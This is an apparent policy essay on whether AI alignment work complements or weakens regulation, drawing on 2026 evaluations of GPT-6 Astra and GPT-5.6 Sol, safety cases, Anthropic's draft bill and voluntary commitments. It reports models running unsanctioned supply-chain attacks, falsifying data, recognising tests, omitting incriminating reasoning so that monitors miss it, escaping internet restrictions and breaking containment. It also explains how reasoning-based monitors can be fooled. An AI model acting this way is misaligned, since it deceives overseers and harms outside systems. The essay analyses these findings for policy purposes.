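Checking the results may be harder. AISI says it reviews the records of its published capability evaluations by hand to make sure cheating has not inflated the scores. Reviewing 30,000 records at 15 minutes each would take one person almost four years of full-time work. An automated grader is faster but makes mistakes. If it misses half of all failures, finding none in 30,000 runs shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 5,000.

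Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, has run an evaluation on nearly this scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo gave the model a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700 on its falsification rate. Without the explanation, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, more than ten times that bound. The result with the explanation was therefore of little use for predicting how the model would behave when its instructions changed.

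The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. A tester who runs 100 scenarios five times each has 500 results, but a model that fails a scenario once will probably fail it again. With *m* runs per scenario and a correlation of *ρ* between them, *n* total runs provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 500 runs are equivalent to about 167. Adding varied scenarios is usually more useful than repeating the same ones.

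### When a model recognises the test

Astra's frequent awareness of being tested makes its runs without misbehaviour harder to interpret. Apollo found that the model's written reasoning showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

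Suppose a model recognises half of its test runs as tests and always behaves well in those. Only 15,000 of 30,000 clean runs then show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour doubles to 1 in 5,000. The evidence is weaker still if the model mainly recognises the runs that would otherwise lead it to misbehave. If it recognises all of those, the clean runs provide no evidence about its behaviour in use, however many there are.

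A model that recognizes a test can also behave worse than it would in use, if it believes that its targets are not real. OpenAI acknowledges both possibilities and says that when a model reasons about how testers will grade or monitor it, they can treat the evaluation much like one the model saw during training. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Claude Opus 5.5, the one model in their study that did not attack, may have behaved well partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left Astra out of the experiments that recreated the incident because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

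Testers detect this mainly by reading the model's reasoning, which is becoming less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes escape detection when testers tell it to. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests that deliberately encouraged evasion, but it still says in its *Safety overview* (2026) of the model that the results show a need for auditing methods beyond reading the reasoning.

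Reasoning that is easy to read can still mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. For example, it inferred that a software maintainer was an AI agent from a file that a human using AI coding tools could just as easily have written. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor may accept such a justification.

They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 also said this when it was dealing with real people. There is no similar reason to trust good behaviour by a model that knows it is being tested. A regulator can therefore put more weight on a failed alignment evaluation than on a passed one. A failure could justify an investigation, a duty to disclose or a temporary halt, during which the developer could try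 to show that the result would not carry over to real use. A pass is much weaker grounds for granting a licence.

### Two comparisons of the same models

In September 2026, AISI and OpenAI published comparisons of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol that pointed in opposite directions.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe AISI's evaluation in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent was working on a hard cybersecurity challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and seemed to have internet access by accident. They ran each scenario five times, with other AI models simulating the responses of websites and people, and switched off the safeguards that normally block harmful cyber activity. They counted how often the agent delivered malicious code to an outside software project.

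A pre-release version of Astra ran supply chain attacks in 29.2% of runs and Sol did in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 never did. These rates may be underestimates, because some runs reached their limit while the agent was still trying to set up a false identity.

OpenAI tested the models on office tasks such as sending messages, managing projects and browsing the web. It made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. Sol produced a misaligned outcome, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of runs, compared with 3.4% for Astra. When OpenAI also gave the models its default policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

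In another test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: misaligned outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| OpenAI: the same, with the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
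| OpenAI: attack on a decoy during hard cyber problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: serious flag in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The difference between 6.3% and 29.2% is too large to be chance variation from small samples, even if the five runs of each AISI scenario are counted as one.

In a decoy test, OpenAI gave the models some of the hardest problems in a cybersecurity benchmark and planted a copy of the answer in a nearby service that they had no permission to attack. Sol attacked the service in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. AISI's test also gave an agent struggling with its task a forbidden shortcut, but the models ranked in the opposite order. This complicates the conclusion that Astra is safer in an office and more dangerous in a cybersecurity challenge.

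Several differences between the tests could explain this:

- **Skill.** AISI counted completed attacks, and a more capable model can complete more of them. But Astra also took other unauthorised actions more often, so skill may not be the whole explanation.
- **Training.** OpenAI trained Astra not to cheat or take unauthorised actions in other tasks. That lesson may have carried over to the decoy, which was part of the test's own infrastructure, but not to software projects elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI says it did not train the model on decoys built to resemble this test.
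- **Test recognition.** Souly and colleagues believe that awareness of the simulation may have driven some of Astra's attacks. The same awareness might have made Astra more careful if it suspected that OpenAI was testing its honesty.
- **Clarity of the rules.** Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often provoked Astra and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.
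- **Human supervision.** In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. It always got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it took as permission in 44% of runs. Sol never asked. With a person there to refuse, Astra might have attacked much less often.

Neither comparison shows which model is better aligned overall. Both organisations designed their tests to provoke misbehaviour, so neither 29.2% nor 3.4% estimates how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary use. The replayed coding tasks are closer to ordinary use, but OpenAI's monitor relied on the models' written reasoning to judge misalignment. Since Astra puts less incriminating information in its reasoning, the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour than of Sol's.

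AISI's results also changed between rounds of testing. OpenAI's system card of 3 September says that Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, in an earlier round. AISI's report of 28 September gives 29%. AISI had made the simulation more realistic after early testing, and the two documents may define an attack differently. But if a law had allowed attacks in up to 20% of runs, Astra would have passed in one round and failed in the other. A law that relies on such a test would have to hold the scenarios, simulator, grader and definition of failure constant, even though developers can more easily train against a fixed test.

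### What regulators can realistically administer

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, argue that policymakers should ask whether anyone can comply with a rule before they adopt it. They separate technical feasibility, which depends on whether agreed methods exist, from institutional feasibility, which depends on whether a government can coordinate and enforce the rule. They identify problems of both kinds with the main tools for regulating AI:

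- **Disclosure** may require information that nobody can collect. An agency also needs expertise to decide what information matters and to verify it.
- **Licensing** needs standards that apply whatever the model is used for, and an agency that can supervise developers and enforce those standards. It may also protect large companies from competition.
- **Auditing** needs uniform criteria that auditors can apply in practice. The auditors must stay independent of the companies they audit, and good audits are expensive.

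The comparison of Astra and Sol supports their point about licensing, because which model is safer depends on the task. It also shows a limit of disclosure, since OpenAI can publish the results of every test it runs but not the failure rate in real use, which nobody has measured.

Guha and colleagues also warn against interpreting a test result without a baseline. They criticise a widely reported 2023 claim that chatbots could help novices create a pandemic, and show that Wikipedia offered similar pointers. Models have become much more capable since then, but test results still need a baseline. A regulator could more easily interpret Astra's 3.4% if it knew how often a human office worker made the same mistakes.

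Their Stanford HAI policy brief favours mandatory reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government supervision. These measures could let governments learn about risks and check companies' claims without greatly expanding their own capacity. Incident reports are especially useful now because they can reveal behaviour that a model would not show in a test it recognised. AISI based its supply-chain scenarios on real incidents and published results about two months after an incident of its own. Government testers have clearly become more capable since Guha and colleagues wrote, but models' ability to recognise tests has made the technical problem harder.

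Reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, though, so tests based on them check for failures that have already happened. Help Net Security quotes AISI as calling the detection of new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

### Safety cases

A safety case, the structured argument introduced at the start, keeps a legal decision from depending on one score. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to justify both developing a system and deploying it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Because a safety case covers only a stated use, a developer could argue that Astra is safe for office work without claiming that it is safe for unsupervised security research.

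The argument can take several forms. AISI has published a template for showing that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and an example of a safety case based on safeguards against misuse. OpenAI could not argue that Astra lacked this ability, because it had concluded that the model reached OpenAI's Critical level of cyber capability.

OpenAI's reasons for releasing Astra in September 2026 can be set out as a three-part safety case. First, the model is better aligned than its predecessor, so it attempts fewer harmful actions. Second, safeguards block many dangerous cyber actions. Third, monitoring every task in which the model uses tools helps catch the rest.

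Combining layers like these can reduce how much testing a developer needs. Suppose a model attempts a serious attack in 1 in 10,000 tasks, the safeguards miss 1 attempt in 10, and the monitor misses 1 in 10 of those. If the layers fail independently, an attack succeeds in 1 in a million tasks. Testing each layer separately would take far fewer runs than the three million needed to show this directly. But if the monitor misses every attack that gets past the safeguards, the rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times higher.

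The safeguards around Astra are not fully independent. The monitor reads the model's reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly treats an attack as harmless, the monitor may make the same mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol but says its alignment evaluations make it confident in releasing the model. Its argument therefore depends more on those evaluations, just as the model's ability to recognize tests makes them less reliable. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

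OpenAI's main alignment claim is also only that Astra is better aligned than Sol. This does not show that Astra is safe enough, and AISI's test contradicts the claim for one kind of attack. A regulator could require the developer to address that result in its safety case, which would be better than a system card that reports the result without resolving the conflict.

A safety case can address only the dangers its developer has thought of. The regulator needs people with enough expertise to find weaknesses in the argument and enough access to check the evidence. Each significant update to the model may require a new case. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, and none of the laws and bills in the previous section sets that threshold for alignment.

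## Does alignment work help firms avoid or weaken regulation?

Critics of self-regulation suspect that alignment work helps companies escape oversight. The work might persuade lawmakers that no law is needed. Lawmakers might also take definitions and tests from it and write them into law on terms that suit the company. Or a company might describe ordinary work on model capabilities as safety research, and claim credit for progress it would have made anyway. If any of these weakens the law, alignment and regulation are substitutes in politics, even if they are complements in producing safety.

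### Persuading lawmakers not to act

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) shows how firms can take advantage of the time and money people must spend to get a law passed. In its model of pollution, firms clean up voluntarily until the further gain from a law is too small to justify a campaign. This resembles the usual economic account of entry deterrence, in which a firm makes it less profitable for a rival to enter a market, except that here firms deter the public from entering politics by making it better off.

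A simplified version of the argument shows how much the firms have to do. Suppose a law would be worth *L* to the public, a campaign for it would cost *F*, and the firms' voluntary measures are worth *v*. The public campaigns only if

*L* − *F* > *v*.

Firms that want to prevent the law as cheaply as possible therefore set *v* at *L* − *F*. Suppose the law is worth 100. If a campaign costs 30, firms have to offer measures worth 70, but if it costs 80, measures worth 20 are enough. Campaigns tend to be expensive when the harm is spread over many people, because each of them has little reason to organise.

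In this version, the public gets less protection than the law would have provided but saves the cost of campaigning, so it is no worse off than if it had campaigned. The firms gain if their voluntary measures cost them less than the law would have.

The public can lose if it overestimates the value of the measures. If they appear to be worth 70 but are really worth 20, the public gives up a campaign that would have left it with 70 after costs, and so loses 50. Such misjudgement is a serious danger with alignment, because legislators cannot easily check how well aligned a model is, and even expert testers struggle when a model detects that it is being tested. The public can also lose if the firms abandon the measures once the threat has passed.

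Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory with US data on releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by growth in conservation group membership, and found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their releases. This supports the claim that firms act voluntarily when they fear a law, but does not show that their action prevented one.

Firms may also have other reasons to act. Lyon notes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that pollution may be a symptom of inefficient production, so reducing it could save money. Alignment also has a commercial benefit, because customers prefer a model that does what they ask. A large alignment team is therefore not by itself evidence that a company is trying to forestall regulation.

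Experiments provide more direct evidence that voluntary action reduces demand for regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports that companies' relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes discouraged voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

The closest equivalent in AI to the environmental programmes is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading developers. If people respond to it as they did to those programmes, it could weaken support for a law. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, welcomed initiatives like the Accord but argued that they are not enough, because a single company going back on its commitments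 could endanger the public.

Several of the main arguments against US regulation do not depend on alignment research going well. CSIS attributes the federal government's opposition to state laws to concern that overregulation would hold back AI development. InfoCom reports that President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger that China will catch up. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate is based on the group's own assumptions. Encouraging alignment results might still make these arguments more persuasive, since it is easier to put growth first when the risks seem small.

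### Supplying the definitions and tests

Legislators have to define the behaviour that worries them, and developers have often already done so. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that it published a safety framework and detailed reports on its models, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. It added that the law would hold all covered models to this standard. CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also centre on safety frameworks.

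Writing a company's practice into law can strengthen regulation, because the company can no longer freely abandon it. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. But a law based on existing practice may require little that companies were not already doing. Anthropic also praised SB 53 for giving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures, and that flexibility allows a developer to promise little in its own framework.

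Definitions can also pass from state law back to the companies. In its proposals for federal legislation, Anthropic counts a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls as a critical safety incident but, like California's law, excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Each reuse makes such an exception look more like settled practice, even if nobody has shown that it is wise.

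Developers may have even more influence over tests that do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods nobody has developed. If Congress passed a law based on this blueprint, whoever created those methods would largely decide what the law required. Developers would be well placed to create them because they have the models and many of the experts.

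### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress became public. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and undergo independent evaluation. It would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

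The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that this excludes harms such as AI-powered fraud. Smaller cyberattacks would not qualify either. If officials expected a model to carry out 100 break-ins costing $5 million each, the total damage of $500 million would be too low to qualify.

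Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress.

| Issue | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves | Need a licence from the Commerce Department |
| Stopping a dangerous model | A federal judge decides, at the Commerce Department's request | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict the model |
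| State laws | Overrides laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting; stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | The July text barred new state duties in the same three areas; the November revision would keep stricter state laws |
| Adding rules later | Almost no power for officials to write new rules | Broad power for officials to write new rules |

Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, objected most strongly to the draft's combination of limits on halting a model. The Commerce Department would have to convince a judge to halt it, and the judge would not have to defer to the department or to the independent evaluators. According to Hashim, the judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin notes that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving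 the model in use.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, states could not step in if the Commerce Department failed to act. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states were suing OpenAI in October and asking for an order against further testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. Calvin thinks that one provision of the draft was meant to prevent such orders, and that passing the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law does.

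Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is more favourable in comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He calls the draft "pretty reasonable" and says it improves on FRONTIER by giving auditors continuing employment and better access to information. But he warns that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits.

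Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the criticism in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes at length. He gave a reason for each of the disputed provisions:

- **Thresholds.** The figures came directly from California law, and they would not limit companies' liability or the government's other powers. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.
- **Halting a model.** The power to stop a model is substantial, so courts should guard against its abuse. He added that the standard must not be so high that the government could never use the power.
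- **State laws.** Common national standards make sense for disclosure and incident reporting, and some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a law that doesn't limit regulation at some level. Anthropic would revise the wording to make clearer that states keep an important role.

The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. California uses the figures to define a catastrophic risk that developers must assess and report on, while Anthropic's draft uses them to restrict when a court may stop a model. Mowshowitz objects that the attack on Hugging Face would not have reached the thresholds, which is a good objection to the rule on halting models. But the draft separately requires developers to report a model that breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack.

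Anthropic had recent reason to worry about abuse. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. LawAI says the June action, which used export controls, abruptly created a de facto licensing regime. Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers if they did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

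A court hearing can help prevent abuse, but it takes time. Mowshowitz would let the government stop the model first and have the court review the decision soon afterwards. This seems better suited to a danger that could become irreversible within days. The company would still have a remedy against an unjustified order, though it might lose revenue while it waited.

The override of state laws is hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier position. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that in June 2026 the company said Congress should not override state law unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposed framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argues that the October draft was weaker than that framework and so did not meet the company's own condition.

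The draft is good evidence that a company known for alignment research may seek weaker rules than many safety advocates want. It is less clear that the research helped. Anthropic took the thresholds from a statute, and any company's lawyers could have written the provisions on courts and state laws. The research may have helped indirectly by giving Anthropic credibility. Hashim says the company has long argued that leading in AI would earn it a place in policy discussions in Washington, where it could press for better policy.

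That reputation may have gained the draft a hearing, but it did not protect it from criticism. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company was on the defensive within days of the leak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws. InfoCom reports that by 30 November, Amodei was asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and for companies to remain liable for harm even when they complied with the new rules.

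### Relabelling capability work as safety

A company could also mislead lawmakers without doing any alignment work. A more capable model usually stores more facts, so it may give fewer false answers than its predecessor even if nobody tried to make it more honest. The developer could then present the improvement as a safety advance.

*Safetywashing* (2024) examined how often safety benchmarks allow this. It compared the safety scores of dozens of models with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used to train them. Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both. Those benchmarks rank models in much the same order as capability tests do, so a better score is weak evidence that safety research has achieved anything.

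The improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If a more capable model gives fewer false answers, its users benefit. But the developer would probably have made the model more capable anyway, so the improvement gives lawmakers little reason to relax a rule. The added capability may also make the model more dangerous in other ways. *Safetywashing* therefore proposes that safety research pursue goals that researchers can separate empirically from general progress in capabilities.

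Those correlations describe 2024 models and benchmarks, and some evidence from 2026 is harder to explain as relabelled capability gains. Anthropic's study of automated researchers compared each small model with itself before and after brief training, which removes most of the capability difference found between model generations.

GPT-6 Astra is also more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but did worse in AISI's supply-chain test, so greater capability does not improve the score on every alignment test. A developer could still mislead lawmakers by publicising only the tests on which its newest model does well. A law could make this harder by letting someone other than the developer choose the tests, and by requiring developers to publish the previous model's results alongside the new ones.

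### Developers that ask for binding law

In 2026, some companies with large alignment teams asked for binding rules, which they would have little reason to do if they did alignment work mainly to avoid regulation. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June framework included mandatory testing, at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer, and fines that would rise with repeated violations. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote then that it was time to go beyond transparency to "more serious and binding regulation". In November he warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

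Research into misbehaviour, such as the outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, also gave lawmakers reasons to act. Cimino says the summer's incidents led Anthropic to add two provisions to its draft: a duty to report a model that breaks containment, and a power for courts to halt a model's use inside the company. Mowshowitz thinks the court power would have had no chance of acceptance before the attack.

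Warnings from inside the industry may have had a similar effect. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that this jolted some lawmakers, and that sources considered a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

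This evidence has limits too. The attack on Hugging Face would have alarmed lawmakers even if nobody had studied the agents' reasoning, and a resignation is not a research finding. A firm can also ask for a law without supporting a particular bill. Newsquawk, relaying a Punchbowl report based on unnamed sources, says that disagreements with Anthropic put the senators' agreement on hold. The report does not establish whether Anthropic wanted the bill stronger or weaker.

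### Do these companies want rules that favour them?

Some critics argue that companies ask for regulation because it would hurt their competitors. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve its own interests. *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), published by the conservative website The Patriot Post, asks who would benefit most from the rules proposed by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

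Regulation can protect large companies because some compliance costs do not depend on a company's size. If evaluations and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million but only 0.1% for one earning $20 billion.

Anthropic's proposals would exempt most small competitors from this cost. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June framework covers a developer only if it builds very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules might still discourage start-ups from growing past these thresholds, and they could burden large rivals that had invested less in safety than Anthropic.

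A company can also profit from rules that are too weak. De Bettignies and Robinson model firms that lobby for inefficient rules and then benefit from behaving as "good citizens" under them. In their model, this corporate responsibility can make society better or worse off, depending on the costs of political capture. An AI developer with a strong reputation for safety might prefer weak rules, because a law that forced competitors to match its safety standards would make that reputation less valuable.

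Self-interest could therefore lead Anthropic to favour stricter or weaker regulation, and the fact that a proposal would benefit Anthropic does not show whether the proposal is good. The October draft better fits the charge that Anthropic was protecting itself than the charge that it was trying to shut out start-ups. Its provisions for unlicensed evaluators and a high bar for halting models would protect every large developer from the government but do little to keep out small competitors.

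### Separating alignment work from lobbying

To show that alignment work itself weakened a law, a researcher would need to know what lawmakers would have done without that work. This is difficult because the companies that do the most alignment research also lobby, and both their research and their lobbying increased in 2026.

An experiment could separate the effect of alignment advances from the effect of lobbying. A researcher could randomly assign legislative staff to read about a real advance in alignment, a company's arguments against a bill, both, or neither, and then ask them how strict a law they would support. If reading about the advance alone reduced support for strict laws, this would be evidence that alignment work can weaken regulation without lobbying. The experiment should also include bad results, such as a model deceiving its testers, because these might increase support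 for strict laws more than good results reduce it.

Legislative records could show whether the same thing happens outside an experiment. The strongest evidence would be a sponsor who weakened a bill soon after an unexpected alignment result and cited that result as the reason, without new pressure from lobbyists. The removal of the safety standard from New York's RAISE Act doesn't meet this test, since the known cause was a negotiation with the governor. Neither does Anthropic's draft, which was a company's request and had not changed any law.

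Comparing companies suggests that alignment work does not determine what a company lobbies for. Anthropic and OpenAI both do extensive alignment research, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported the state senate's version of the bill while OpenAI objected to its language on AI and preferred a requirement similar to one in Illinois.

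The environmental experiments come closest to showing the effect that critics fear, because they measured how voluntary action changed people's support for regulation. But they tested companies' programmes rather than technical research, and AI lawmakers in 2026 were also responding to well-publicised failures. None of the disputes over AI bills that year isolates the effect of alignment work on the strength of a law.

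## Have voluntary safety commitments worked in place of law?

If voluntary measures protected people as well as a law would, it would matter much less whether they made a law less likely. AI developers have made public safety promises to governments since 2023, and researchers have checked how well the developers kept some of them.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

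In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreed on about 76% of the 480 decisions, and settled the rest with their colleagues. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

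The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none met all three indicators. The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but with those scores it cannot exceed 21%. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, and Wang and colleagues say market forces clearly encourage this.

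A low score does not prove a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security practices secret. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with a child-safety organisation, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

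A company could also score high without the commitments having changed its behavior. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fit the commitments better.

The more serious problem is that nobody had set up a way to monitor the companies. Almost a year and a half after the first of them signed, researchers who had reviewed hundreds of documents could not tell whether most companies were protecting their model weights. A legislature relying on these promises would not have been able to tell either.

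### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

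Anthropic removed this promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version relies instead on a roadmap for safety work, published risk reports and outside review of those reports. Semafor reports that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

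Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with honesty for withdrawing the promise openly instead of quietly breaking it. But he writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has basically given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to it.

A simple calculation shows why competition makes such a promise hard to keep. Suppose that pausing for *t* months costs a company *c* a month in lost business, and that breaking the promise costs it *R* in lost trust. If the company cares only about money, it keeps the promise when

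*ct* < *R*.

In an invented example, a company has promised to pause. Each month of pausing costs it $1 billion if rivals keep going, and breaking the promise costs $2 billion. A four-month pause would cost $4 billion, so the company breaks its promise. If its rivals had to pause too, each month might cost only $0.2 billion. The pause would then cost $0.8 billion, and the company would keep its promise. A company can also reduce *R*, the cost of breaking the promise, by withdrawing the promise before a pause is due.

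Competition therefore threatens long pauses more than promises that are easy to keep, such as describing a model's capabilities. If a law binds every developer, each loses less ground to competitors by pausing. Anthropic's reference to the lack of regulation fits this explanation, though a company that simply wanted to keep training would also have reason to cite it.

Competition can also spread good practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Embedded evaluators may be an example. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI soon promised the same. However, hosting a few evaluators is a much smaller burden on a developer than stopping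 work for months.

### Restraint in 2026

Developers did slow down several times in 2026, although no AI law required it.

| Company | What it did | When | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Held back its Mythos model | February to June | The company's own decision, before the summer's incidents |
| Meta | Delayed its Muse model | April to September | Safety concerns, according to its chief executive |
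| OpenAI | Paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks; kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August | August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Announced 31 August | Its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests |
| OpenAI | Paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | September | An agent in training had got around internet restrictions |
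| OpenAI | Shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |
| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | November to January | Work on security and alignment, while Congress considered several bills |

Three of these steps, OpenAI's two pauses in training and Anthropic's halt to cybersecurity evaluations, directly followed incidents. They show that companies will stop after something goes wrong, which is useful but does less for safety than stopping beforehand.

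OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for self-regulation. The company tested the model's alignment, got a bad result and held the model back, which is roughly what a law requiring models to pass an alignment evaluation would have made it do. But this came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI was under far more scrutiny than before. It might not have been so cautious a year earlier.

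The delays to Mythos and Muse began before that attack, so it can't have prompted them. Amodei says Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos. If so, at least one company accepted a substantial loss without a legal order. The evidence for both delays comes mainly from the companies' own chief executives.

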